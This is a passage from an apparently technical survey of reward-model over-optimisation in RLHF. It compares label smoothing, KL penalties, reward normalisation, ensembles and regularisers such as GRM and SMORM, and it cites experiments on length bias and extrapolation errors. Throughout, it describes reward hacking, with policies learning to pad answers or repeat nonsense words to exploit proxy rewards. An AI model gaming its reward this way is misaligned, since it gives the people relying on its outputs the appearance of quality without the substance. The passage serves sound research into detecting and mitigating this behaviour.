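| Plain | 2.16 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.07 |

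At β = 1, the gold score is 0.75 higher with smoothing than without it, but the KL is also lower, at 0.25 nats instead of 0.91. Using the plain scores with a β large enough to give the same KL raises the gold score by 0.61, so most of the apparent protection from smoothing comes from optimising less. The starting model, which has had no optimisation, has the best gold score in the table.

The remaining 0.14 is a real effect of smoothing. Large gaps shrink more than small ones, so E loses more of its lead over D than it would if all the scores were divided by the same number. The order of the responses doesn't change, so best-of-n would still pick E, but the ideal policy for PPO is slightly better. If E really deserved its score of 4, the same compression would lower the average gold score at this KL from 2.57 to 2.55.

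PPO is therefore affected by the size of reward scores as well as their order. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) supports this with experiments. It replaced Bradley–Terry rewards with a transformed version that preserves their order, and reports less overfitting and better helpfulness and harmlessness, as judged by a separate model. The transformation also changed how the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards combined when added, so reshaping a single score doesn't explain all of the gain.

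*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that if a reward ranks all responses correctly, the ideal policy still improves on the starting model, however inaccurate the sizes of the reward's scores are. In the example, the gold score falls below its starting value only because the reward ranks E wrongly.

### Gold scores at equal KL

If shrinking the scores is like raising β, experiments on the KL penalty are indirect evidence about smoothing. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty while training a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against a proxy of the same size. At a given KL, runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without one, but their gold scores were not measurably better. The gold score levelled off earlier in training, so the penalty acted like early stopping. The team warned that the result might be particularly sensitive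 to training settings.

Opinions differ on how general this is. Lambert writes that a higher penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given KL, although reaching that KL may take more training steps. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tested several penalty strengths and found that the gold score rose consistently only while the model stayed close to its starting point. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, say that the penalty slows training and may not improve performance. They note that some recent teams have dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, but that dropping it with a learned reward model risks reward hacking.

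If Gao and colleagues are right, uniformly reducing scores has no benefit that a developer couldn't get from a larger β or a shorter run. A fair test of smoothing therefore has to compare gold scores at equal KL, not after equal numbers of PPO steps. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared a new training algorithm with PPO by varying the KL coefficient and plotting each run's final reward against its KL. The two algorithms gave similar curves. An experiment on smoothing could plot gold scores against KL in the same way.

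KL is suitable here because both sides of the comparison use PPO, but it is an imperfect measure of optimisation. Gao and colleagues point out that a language model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the KL without affecting either score.

### When rewards are normalised

Many implementations of PPO normalise the rewards during training, usually by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This can cancel a change of scale before it has any effect. For example, halving every score also halves the standard deviation, so the normalised scores stay the same. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* proves that any two rewards that differ only by a positive factor and a constant become identical after this normalisation.

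Whether normalisation also cancels the interaction with β depends on when it happens. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source versions of PPO normalise the reward model's score before subtracting the KL penalty. This order removes any uniform change in the score's scale, whatever the value of β.

*REINFORCE++* (2025), a simplified relative of PPO, does it the other way round. It subtracts the penalty first and then normalises the result, which is called the advantage. Let c be the factor that multiplies all the scores and k the penalty before β is applied. Apart from the subtraction of the mean, the normalised advantage is

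(c·r − β·k) / sd(c·r − β·k) = (r − (β/c)·k) / sd(r − (β/c)·k),

where sd is the standard deviation over the batch. Halving the scores still has the same effect as doubling β. If β is 0, as in the PPO runs of Yang and colleagues, c disappears.

Even without normalisation, the optimiser may cancel much of the effect of reward scale. The scale changes the size of the gradient, but Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, adjusts its steps to the typical size of recent gradients. Gao and colleagues cite this as a reason why rescaling their proxies probably had no impact on reinforcement learning. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that PPO runs followed similar paths whether or not rewards were divided by a running standard deviation.

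These methods cancel only a uniform change of scale. In the five-response example, E leads A by twice as much as D does before smoothing, and by about 1.4 times as much afterwards. Dividing all the scores by the same number can't restore the original ratio. Because settings differ so much, a report on smoothing and PPO should give β, the normalisation method and the KL reached. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) lists reward normalisation as optional, so readers can't assume a given experiment used it.

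### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Smaller scores can also slow training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves a lower limit on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount. Other things being equal, this limit is proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance (the average squared difference between a response's score and the mean score for its prompt). Halving all the scores divides V by four and raises the limit by a factor of about 1.6.

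Normalisation can undo the shrinkage when it is uniform, but not when scores shrink more for some prompts than for others. To demonstrate this, the team multiplied a gold reward model's scores by 0.001 for half of the prompts. The order of the responses to each prompt stayed the same, so accuracy was still 100%. After the team normalised all the reward models to the same overall scale, the altered one had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.26 for the original and between 0.31 and 0.63 for five ordinary proxies. The proxies ranked only 59% to 66% of the starting model's response pairs correctly. Even so, the language model's gold score rose much more slowly with the altered reward model than with less accurate ones.

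Across the altered model and the five proxies, variance correlated at 0.98 with the increase in the reward used for training after one epoch, and at 0.83 with the increase in gold score. The experiment used RLOO, another relative of PPO, and averaged three runs for each reward model. The altered model is an extreme case, since label smoothing does not produce a 1,000-fold reduction.

Smoothing shrinks large score gaps proportionally more than small ones. Suppose the two responses to one prompt are 4 points apart and those to another are 0.5 points apart, a ratio of 8. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 reduces the gaps to 2.05 and 0.40, a ratio of about 5. If the developer then normalises all the scores together, the prompt with the marginal preference has more influence on training than before, and the one with the clear preference has less. This could do harm, because a reward model is most likely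 to get marginal preferences wrong.

In the same experiments, training for long enough with an ordinary proxy made the gold score level off sooner and sometimes fall. A reward model that delays this by slowing learning will look more robust in any test that ends before that point.

### How smoothing can change the order

The argument for best-of-n assumed that label smoothing preserves the order of reward scores. It does for any pair of responses with plenty of comparison data, but it may not for responses that are never compared directly.

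Suppose four responses, A, B, C and D, have true rewards of 5, 0, 4 and 2. The training data compare only A with B, C with D, and D with B. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 shrinks the fitted gap between A and B from 5 to 2.14, and each of the other two gaps from 2 to 1.42. A reward model can match all three fitted gaps exactly, which puts A 2.14 points above B and C 2.83 points above B. Best-of-n sampling will then pick C over A, although A has the higher true reward.

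The order changed because smoothing shrinks one large gap more than two smaller gaps that add up to nearly the same total. This reversal made the choice worse, but it could have improved the choice if A's 5-point lead had been an error in the data. The outcome depends on which responses are compared in the data, and smoothing works the same way in both cases.

Order can also change because a real network doesn't fit all of its data equally well. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, studied whether an image classifier's confidence separates its correct predictions from its mistakes. They tested classifiers on a mixture of ordinary photographs and sketches, which were unlike the training images, and looked at the most confident tenth of the predictions:

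| Smoothing weight in their convention | Errors on photographs | Errors on sketches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 17.8% |
| 0.2 | 3.3% | 24.1% |
| 0.3 | 3.8% | 27.4% |

Smoothing lowered the overall error rate, but it made the most confident predictions less reliable, especially on unfamiliar images. Xia and colleagues explain this through the gradient, and their reasoning carries over to reward models. Let p be the share of people who prefer the response that the reward model scores higher. Averaged over the labels, smoothing adds

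ε(2p − 1)

to the gradient of the gap. A positive value narrows the gap. With ε = 0.1, a lead that 95% of people would endorse gets an extra 0.09, while one on which people are evenly divided gets nothing. If most people disagree with the model's ranking, the term is negative and slightly widens the mistaken lead. Smoothing therefore restrains justified leads more than unjustified ones, which could leave overrated responses higher in the order.

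That would help explain why Yang and colleagues found smoothing worse than their other baselines, when the argument from order alone implies it should do about as well as the plain loss. However, the evidence comes from image classifiers. Their confidence was compared across different images, whereas best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt.

Researchers could test with fairly little compute whether label smoothing changes how reward models order responses. They could train several plain and several smoothed reward models on the same data, with different random seeds, and have all of them score one fixed set of responses. They would then count how often a plain and a smoothed model pick different winners at each n. Two plain models with different seeds will also disagree on some prompts, so only disagreement beyond that level would count as an effect of smoothing. Comparing the gold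 scores of the differing picks would show whether the changes help. If the picks differ on 10% of prompts, for example, an overall gain of 0.1 in gold score requires an average gain of one point on those prompts. A rank correlation over all the responses would be less useful, because most changes in order don't affect the winner.

For PPO, the researchers would also need to separate the effect of the scores' order from that of their size. They could compress a plain reward model's scores with the fitted-gap formula, measuring each score from that of a typical response to the same prompt. The compressed scores would be similar in size to smoothed scores but keep the plain model's order. The researchers could then run PPO against the plain, compressed and smoothed scores at several values of β, and plot gold score against KL. If the compressed and smoothed scores gave the same curve, the effect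 of smoothing would come from size alone. If their curves differed by more than the variation between seeds, smoothing would also have changed how the reward model orders responses.

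## Random label errors and systematic reward errors

Label smoothing treats every recorded preference as equally likely to be wrong, whatever the two responses look like. That suits random mistakes, such as a labeller clicking the wrong button. Best-of-n and PPO, however, exploit errors that follow a pattern. If labellers tend to prefer long answers, the reward model learns to overrate length, and a language model can raise its score by writing more. Duan and colleagues trace misleading rewards both to noisy and subjective annotation and to the tendency of neural networks to rely on superficial cues that happen to predict the labels.

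### Smoothing under random noise

The case for using label smoothing to counter wrong labels comes mainly from Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* They replaced 20% of the training labels in three image datasets with random labels, then tested on correctly labelled images. With a smoothing weight of 0.1 in the image-classification convention, one network's accuracy rose from 57.1% to 60.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 80.4% to 84.0% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, accuracy rose at most from 70.9% to 71.6%, and a smoothing weight of 0.6 lowered it slightly.

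These gains are odd, because smoothing does the opposite of what the theory of label noise recommends. Suppose each label has a probability e of being reversed, and write ℓ(Δ) for the plain loss −log σ(Δ). A developer who knows e can train on

[(1 − e)·ℓ(Δ) − e·ℓ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2e).

The corrected loss, averaged over the random reversals, equals the plain loss on the correct labels. Label smoothing adds a multiple of ℓ(−Δ), whereas this correction subtracts a multiple of it.

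Lukasik and colleagues attribute the gains to shrinkage of the weights. For a linear model with a squared loss and centred features, they show that smoothing multiplies every weight by the same factor, which is 1 − 2ε when there are two labels. For linear classifiers with the usual loss, they prove that the term smoothing adds to the loss is smallest when all the weights are zero. Shrinkage helps against random errors because they have no pattern, so a network can fit them only by memorising individual examples. On the mislabelled CIFAR-100 training images, a smoothing weight of 0.2 cut the share for which the network repeated the wrong label from 17.9% to 8.3% and raised the share it classified correctly from 39.9% to 53.0%.

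Müller and colleagues had found that distillation from a teacher network trained with label smoothing produced a worse student when the labels were clean. But with 20% label noise on CIFAR-10, smoothing the teacher's labels raised the student's accuracy from 80.4% to 87.0%.

Preference data may not meet the conditions of these experiments. The chance of an error was the same for every image, the test images came from the same source as the training images, and nobody searched for images that the classifier would misjudge. The 20% label noise was also milder than it would be in preference data. With 100 categories, the true label remained about 400 times as common as any particular wrong one, whereas a preference pair has only one wrong label, which receives all the errors.

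Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, found that the advantage disappears when there is a lot of noise. In the notation used here, if ε* is the best smoothing weight for clean labels, the best one for labels with an error rate of e is

ε = (ε* − e) / (1 − 2e).

With ε* = 0.1, this gives a weight of 0.06 at an error rate of 5%, zero at 10% and −0.3 at 25%. A negative weight makes the targets more extreme than 1 and 0, to make up for errors that have already softened the average label. Tests on small datasets agreed with the formula in that the best weight moved from positive to negative as the noise increased. The formula describes averages over unlimited data and leaves out memorisation, which may be why Lukasik and colleagues still saw gains from heavy smoothing. But if 20–30% of human preference labels are wrong, as the estimates behind the earlier 25% noise runs suggest,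 even purely random errors don't clearly justify smoothing.

### Errors that depend on the response

Shoham, Avidor and Israel (2021), in *An Exploration into why Output Regularization Mitigates Label Noise*, offer another explanation, which also shows where the protection ends. They prove that as smoothing gets stronger, the loss approaches a symmetric one, meaning that its values for the two possible labels add up to a constant C. With a symmetric loss ℓ and an error rate of e, the average loss is

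(1 − e)·ℓ(Δ) + e·ℓ(−Δ) = (1 − 2e)·ℓ(Δ) + e·C.

The constant has no effect on training, and the factor 1 − 2e only changes the scale. The same reward model is therefore best with or without the errors, as long as e is the same for every pair. If e is higher for some kinds of pair, those pairs get less weight in training. If e exceeds one half for them, the factor becomes negative and the reward model learns the wrong preference.

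Suppose 10% of all labels are wrong. If the errors are random, labellers choose the better response 90% of the time in every kind of pair, and smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers the target for that response from 90% to 82%. Suppose instead that the worse response is much longer in one pair out of six, that labellers choose it 60% of the time in those pairs, and that they make no other mistakes. The overall error rate is still 10%. In the affected pairs, smoothing raises the target for the better response from 40% to 42%, so the reward model still learns to prefer the worse one. The target stays below 50% for any ε below one half.

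*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses this distinction to test classifiers. In one setting, every training label is equally likely to be wrong. In the other, only labels in minority subgroups can be wrong, at rates of up to 60%. The paper describes the second setting as a previously overlooked challenge.

### Length bias

Length bias is the best-documented systematic error in reward models. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF normally brings. It also reports that removing the part of the score explained by length raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. GPT-4 is also biased towards longer answers when used as a judge.

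Reward models can also learn a bias towards longer responses from data that doesn't explicitly favour them. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trained a plain Bradley–Terry model on about 80,000 preference pairs of this kind and found a correlation of 0.53 between a response's length and its reward. The correlation alone doesn't prove bias, because longer answers may be better.

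In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by holding correctness fixed. For each question in a set of school mathematics problems, they collected a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer. The padded versions averaged 477 words, compared with 171 for the originals. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. All five reward models tested showed a significant difference. An older one favoured the padded answers, while several newer ones penalised them, sometimes enough to prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to training data that developers had curated to remove the bias towards long answers.

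The same five models were also all biased against hedging. When a correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The length bias, by contrast, differs in direction between reward models. Within each model, both biases are consistent enough for an optimiser to exploit.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with GRPO, a relative of PPO, doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat benchmark. Most of the extra text was evidently unnecessary, because with the paper's method, which rescales the reward to discourage unnecessary length, answers averaged 1,178 tokens and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

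Correcting the reward model before reinforcement learning may not be enough. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) found that the generative reward models used to train its reasoning model preferred longer outputs regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Offline checks and corrections often failed to prevent length bias during reinforcement learning, so the team monitored length throughout training and recalibrated the reward models when the language model began to exploit them. Label smoothing is also applied before reinforcement learning, and it doesn't take length into account.

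### A reward model with two features

A small example shows what smoothing does to such a bias. Suppose a reward model scores responses on only two features, quality and length, and gives each a weight. First let every training pair differ in one feature only, by one unit. When quality differs, people prefer the better response 90% of the time. When length differs, they prefer the longer one 70% of the time. The table gives the fitted weights, with ε = 0.1, and adds a third, spurious feature that predicts the preferred response 99% of the time:

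| Feature | Preferred | Plain weight | Smoothed weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 |
| Length | 70% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Spurious feature | 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 |

Under the plain loss, it takes 2.6 units of extra length to outweigh one unit of quality. After smoothing it takes 2.3, so the smoothed model is slightly easier to exploit. For example, if a response is one unit worse than another but 2.4 units longer, only the smoothed model ranks it higher.

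Smoothing reduces the spurious feature's weight relative to quality from 2.1 to 1.4, because it shrinks the largest gaps most. In data of this kind, smoothing reduces the relative weight of whichever feature is strongest, whether or not that feature reflects quality.

This rule reverses when both features differ in every pair, as they usually do in real data. Suppose the chosen response is the better one 90% of the time and the longer one 70% of the time, and that these two facts are independent once the choice is known. The plain weights are still 2.20 and 0.85. When the better response is also the longer one, its lead is 3.04 under the plain loss and 1.85 after smoothing. When the better response is shorter, its lead is 1.35 before smoothing and 1.02 after. Quality plus length must therefore come to 1.85, and quality minus length to 1.02, which gives weights of 1.43 and 0.41. The same calculation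 for quality and the spurious feature gives weights of 0.29 and 1.90:

| | Plain | Smoothed, one feature differs | Smoothed, both differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of length that outweigh one of quality | 2.6 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Weight of the spurious feature relative to quality | 2.1 | 1.4 | 6.6 |

Smoothing now makes length harder to exploit, but it makes the spurious feature far more dominant. The strong feature alone brings the gap close to its limit, so the weaker one can add little. Some mixture of the two kinds of pair would keep the balance the same as under the plain loss.

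Whether smoothing helps depends on how the features are combined in the training pairs and on whether quality is the strongest of them. The loss does not distinguish quality from the other features. Even when smoothing helps, the weight on length stays positive, as it does when smoothing doesn't help. The reward model therefore still rewards length, which a language model can usually add more easily than quality.

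Research on classifiers gives conflicting answers about how random errors affect this balance. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, studied linear models with enough weights to memorise their whole training set. A model that relies on a spurious feature has to memorise the examples where that feature is misleading. A model that relies on the right feature has to memorise only the wrong labels. If the spurious feature is right for a share γ of examples and a share e of the labels are wrong, the right feature saves memorising a fraction

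(1 − γ)(1 − 2e)

of the data. At an error rate of 25%, half of this advantage is gone, so random errors push the model towards the spurious feature. Qiao and Low confirmed the effect in synthetic data. On real benchmarks, methods that were more robust to noise did not clearly do better, and the authors suspect that the problem is less pronounced in practice.

*Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports the opposite effect, with random label errors reducing a model's reliance on spurious features. The results probably differ because this method draws new errors for every batch, which a network can't memorise, whereas Qiao and Low's errors stay the same throughout training. Changing errors are also closer to label smoothing, which has the same average effect on the gradient. This is evidence that smoothing can weaken a shortcut, but it comes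 from classification, where nothing optimises against the trained model.

### Responses unlike the training data

A reward model can also make extrapolation errors, which are errors on kinds of responses that it never saw in training. These can occur even when every label is correct. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* measured them during PPO, using a gold model based on Llama-3-8B and smaller proxies. Each proxy learned to predict the next token of its training responses as well as to score them. A response counted as unsupported if the proxy gave practically no probability to at least one of its tokens.

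The team then paired each response generated during PPO with the starting model's response to the same prompt, and checked whether the proxy and the gold model scored the same one higher. Across three PPO runs, they agreed on 72% to 76% of the supported responses, about the same as on ordinary test pairs, but on only 58% to 62% of the unsupported ones. The share of unsupported responses grew as training went on. The training labels came from the gold model, so inconsistent human labelling can't explain the drop in agreement. Part of the drop may be because the unsupported responses were closer in quality to the starting model's, which would make them harder to compare.

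Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, ran experiments with four language models and 15 datasets. They found that reward-hacked responses were extreme outliers in the reward model's internal representation, compared with the starting model's responses, while normal responses after RLHF were not.

Label smoothing has no direct way to correct these scores. Consider a reward model that gives each feature k of a response a weight w_k, and let d_k be how much more of that feature the chosen response has than the rejected one. The gradient for the weight is the sum, over all training pairs, of

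[σ(Δ) − (1 − ε)] · d_k.

If a feature never differs between the two responses in a training pair, d_k is always zero, and so is the gradient with respect to that feature's weight, whatever the value of ε. For example, if no training response repeats a nonsense word 50 times, the weight on such repetition stays at its initial value. If that value is positive, PPO may learn to produce the repetition. In a real network, features share parameters, so smoothing does change the scores of unfamiliar responses, but only as a side effect of fitting familiar ones. Lukasik and colleagues accordingly describe smoothing as a data-dependent regulariser.

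Random label errors also tend to average out when several people label the same pair, unlike extrapolation errors. A trained reward model gives the same wrong score to the same response every time, so PPO can return to that response and make similar ones more likely.

### Whether smaller weights limit extrapolation

A defender of smoothing can reply that the side effect may be useful, because if smoothing makes the weights smaller, the score should rise more slowly as responses move away from the training data. In the first version of the two-feature example, ten extra units of length add 8.5 points under the plain loss and 6.6 after smoothing.

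But the weight on quality also shrinks, by 31% in that version compared with 22% for length, so padding becomes more attractive relative to improving the answer. In the second version, length loses 51% and quality 35%, so padding becomes less attractive and the reply holds. If all weights shrink by the same proportion, as they do in the squared-loss case that Lukasik and colleagues analysed, best-of-n picks the same responses as before, and PPO behaves as if the KL coefficient were higher.

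Lukasik and colleagues showed smoothing correcting label errors that all went in one direction. They relabelled 5% of the examples in one of two classes as the other, which moved the boundary between the classes towards the affected one. Smoothing moved it back, and so did an ordinary penalty on large weights. A scalar reward model has no comparable boundary to move, because a score gap of zero always means that both responses are equally likely to be preferred. A preference for longer responses appears as a weight on length, which this correction wouldn't remove.

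*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* trained its proxies with weight decay, which directly shrinks the weights, and PPO still over-optimised them. But the decay was probably too weak to matter, so this result probably doesn't settle whether shrinking the weights reduces over-optimisation. Weight decay usually multiplies the weights at each training step by one minus the product of the learning rate and the decay setting. With the paper's values of 0.00002 and 0.1, even 2,000 steps would shrink the weights by only 0.4%.

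Smoothing doesn't always make weights smaller, which is a more serious difficulty. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *For Better or For Worse?*, prove that a linear classifier trained with smoothed labels relies almost entirely on features that vary little within each class, even if those features are spurious. The smoothed loss is lowest when all gaps are the same size, and a feature that always differs by the same amount can make them exactly equal.

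For example, suppose the chosen response is better by 1 unit in half of the training pairs and by 3 units in the rest, and always contains 0.1 units more of some stock phrase. With ε = 0.1, the reward model can give every pair the ideal gap of 2.20 only by ignoring quality and giving the phrase a weight of 22. A language model that used one more unit of the phrase would then gain 22 points. With long training under the plain loss, the weight on quality would instead approach ten times the weight on the phrase.

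Chidambaram and Ge tested the theory by changing one colour value of a single pixel in each training image to reveal the label, while leaving the test images unchanged. Logistic regression with smoothed labels had a high test error at every smoothing weight they tried, because it relied on the pixel. With weight decay the error was much lower. A small neural network showed the same pattern when the background shade of handwritten digits revealed the label.

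Reward models are unlikely to fully meet these conditions. The spurious feature has to predict the label almost perfectly, which is difficult when human labellers often disagree. The pixel experiment also ran for 100 epochs, whereas reward models usually train for one or two, which may be too few for a small feature to acquire such a large weight. Still, smoothing and weight decay had opposite effects on the same data, so evidence that weight decay limits extrapolation would not necessarily apply to smoothing.

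## Regularisers that act on unfamiliar responses

If over-optimisation comes mainly from wrong scores on unfamiliar responses, methods that change those scores should reduce it, even if they do not change the training labels. Label smoothing changes the labels and affects the scores of unfamiliar responses only as a side effect.

The two approaches address different kinds of doubt. Suppose 1,000 people compare two responses and split evenly. Nobody can predict the next person's choice, but the data show that the score gap should be close to zero. Then suppose a response repeats a nonsense word 50 times, unlike anything in the training pairs. People would agree that the response is bad, yet its score could be almost anything. Statisticians call the first kind of doubt, about the next person's choice, aleatoric, and the second kind, about the score, epistemic. More data can remove only epistemic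 doubt. Smoothing applies the same doubt to every pair's label, so it doesn't indicate which scores are unreliable.

### Ensembles that penalise disagreement

Coste and colleagues estimated doubt about scores by training five reward models on the same data. The five differed only in the random starting weights of the scoring layer and in the order of the training pairs. If their scores for a response disagree, some of them must be wrong. The team tried three ways of combining k scores into one:

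mean: m = (r_1 + … + r_k)/k

worst case: min(r_1, …, r_k)

uncertainty-weighted: m − λ·v

Here v is the variance of the k scores, and λ sets the penalty for disagreement. Invented scores for three responses show the difference, with λ = 0.5:

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Bad, overrated by one member | 7, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.2 | 1 | −0.7 |
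| Bad, overrated by all | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 |

The mean ranks both bad responses above the good one. The other two methods reject the response that a single member overrates, but they can't detect an error that all five members make.

In the gold-model experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences labelled the pairs, and the main proxies had 44 million parameters. Best-of-n sampling did not over-optimise the ensemble's worst-case or uncertainty-weighted score, whether the labels were clean or 25% of them were wrong. It over-optimised the ensemble's mean score only when the labels were noisy. Final gold scores were about 30% higher than the single models' average with clean labels and up to 75% higher with noisy ones, although these percentages depend on where the score's zero is set.

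Comparing the mean with the uncertainty-weighted score supports the diagnosis well, because both used the same five reward models and the same noisy labels. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the models was enough to stop the gold score from falling, without changing the training loss.

Under PPO without a KL penalty, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scores reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without notably lowering the gold score. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the gold score.

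Label smoothing affects PPO partly as a larger β would, because it shrinks reward gaps. At ε = 0.1, it shrinks a gap of 0.5 to 0.397, which is like multiplying β by 1.26, and a gap of 8 to 2.19, which is like multiplying β by 3.6. Smoothing would therefore have provided only part of the restraint that PPO needed with the single model, and that kind of restraint lowered the gold score.

Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement among the reward models during PPO. When the reward was the mean score, the variance among the models' scores nearly tripled with clean labels. With noisy labels, it started much higher and still grew about 2.5 times, compared with about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted score. PPO evidently moved towards responses on which the reward models disagreed, unless a penalty discouraged it. The higher starting point shows that the two kinds of doubt overlap in practice,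 since wrong labels make the scores less certain.

### Errors that every member shares

Suppose each ensemble member's score is the true reward plus a shared error b and an individual error e_i. If the individual errors are independent, averaging k members divides the variance from these errors by k but leaves b unchanged. The variance among members depends only on the individual errors, so a penalty for disagreement has no effect on b either.

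The ensemble members in this experiment had the same pretrained network, the same pairs and the same wrong labels, so they could easily have made the same errors. Coste and colleagues found a noticeable gain from increasing the ensemble from three members to four, but in most cases little from adding a fifth. Shared errors would explain why the gains level off, though this result doesn't prove that they are the cause.

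*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning with ensembles whose members also came from separate pretraining runs. The separately pretrained ensembles generalised better, but some reward hacking remained because all the members made similar errors. Similar errors probably also explain the repeated nonsense words that Yang and colleagues got when they ran PPO against the lowest of three scores.

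Adding members to a reward-model ensemble helps against errors that vary with the random seed. But a length bias that comes from the labels would appear in every member, so the ensemble would give longer responses higher scores with little disagreement between members.

### Preserving the language model's features

A reward model usually starts as a language model whose next-token output layer has been replaced by a scoring layer with random weights. Call these weights w and the network's internal representation of a response h, so that the score is w·h. The gradient of the plain loss with respect to the chosen response's h is

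−(1 − σ(Δ))·w.

Early in training, w is close to random, so the first updates push the representation in an arbitrary direction. This can damage features the network learned from far more text than the preference data contain.

Yang and colleagues tested for such damage by training two reward models on only 8,000 pairs, updating the whole network in one and only the scoring layers in the other. Full training did better on new pairs from the same source (66.1% against 62.2%) but worse on HHH-Alignment (65.1% against 68.8%), though the HHH-Alignment difference is only about eight pairs. With 40,000 training pairs, full training did better on both.

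Their own method, GRM, keeps the original output layer beside the new scoring layer and trains both on the same representation. The total loss is

(1 − α)·L_reward + α·L_text.

In the version that worked best, L_text rewards the network for giving the chosen response y a high probability π(y|x):

L_text = −log σ(0.1·log π(y|x)).

For a response of ordinary length, π(y|x) is tiny, so the formula is almost exactly −0.1·log π(y|x), which is ordinary next-token training at a low weight. With α = 0.01, the log-probability has a weight of only 0.001 in the total loss, but the representation still has to remain useful for generating text, which limits how far the preference labels can distort it.

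The team also gives an argument aimed directly at over-optimisation. It adds to the reward loss a penalty proportional to the best value that any language model could reach against the current scores, after paying the KL penalty. That value is β log Z, where

Z = Σ π_start(y|x)·e^(r(x,y)/β)

and the sum runs over every possible response y. An overrated response raises Z even if no training pair resembles it, whereas the smoothed loss includes only the training pairs. Computing Z is impractical, however. Yang and colleagues rewrite the penalty as a text-generation loss for the ideal policy, then substitute the separate output layer for that policy. The substitution is reasonable but breaks the exact link between the penalty and the scores.

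The accuracy results fit the intended mechanism. With Gemma-2B trained on 40,000 pairs, GRM was 2.7 points more accurate than the plain model on new pairs from the training source and 8.4 points more accurate on HHH-Alignment. Label smoothing slightly lowered accuracy on both tests.

GRM's gold score rose under both best-of-n and PPO in the original experiments, but only under PPO when Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B proxies on different data. This may be because best-of-n chooses among responses that the starting model already writes, so it mainly tests whether the proxy can rank ordinary answers to unfamiliar prompts. GRM preserves text-generation features, which may help more with the strange text that PPO can also produce. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that GRM is designed to limit exploitation and is not guaranteed to rank pairs correctly.

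### Joint training on attribute scores

Zhang and colleagues' method, SMORM, has one scoring layer trained on preference pairs and another trained to predict the attribute ratings by minimising the squared error. The layers share a representation, which must retain the distinctions needed to predict the ratings. It should therefore help separate responses that are merely long from those that are helpful.

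With Gemma-2B proxies trained on Skywork80K, SMORM had higher gold scores than all the baselines under both best-of-n and PPO. When the proxies were trained on Unified-Feedback and the prompts were also drawn from it, SMORM's gold score rose throughout optimisation under both methods. ODIN, an earlier method that scores length separately, raised the gold score modestly under best-of-n but lowered it under PPO, so correcting for length alone did not prevent over-optimisation under PPO.

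The attribute ratings contain information that the plain proxy and GRM were not trained on, which could explain some of SMORM's advantage. One baseline averaged the scores of a preference model and an attribute model that were trained separately. Its gold score rose steadily under both best-of-n and PPO, but under best-of-n it was lower than the plain proxy's. SMORM, which was trained jointly on the same two kinds of label, did better, and its preference score alone worked about as well as the average of its preference and attribute scores. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the shared representation.

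The accompanying theorem is weaker evidence. It states that the average attribute score r_m and the preference score r_s satisfy

r_m ≥ c·r_s − δ

for some constants c and δ. This is supposed to guarantee that a response with a high preference score also has reasonable attributes. But the theorem assumes bounded features, and any two bounded scores satisfy such an inequality if δ is large enough. Without a small value for δ, it gives no protection against an overrated response.

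### Sparse and compressed representations

Duan and colleagues separate the two kinds of doubt explicitly in their Bayesian non-negative reward model. The score is a sum over 1,024 factors,

r = Σ θ_k·Φ_k,

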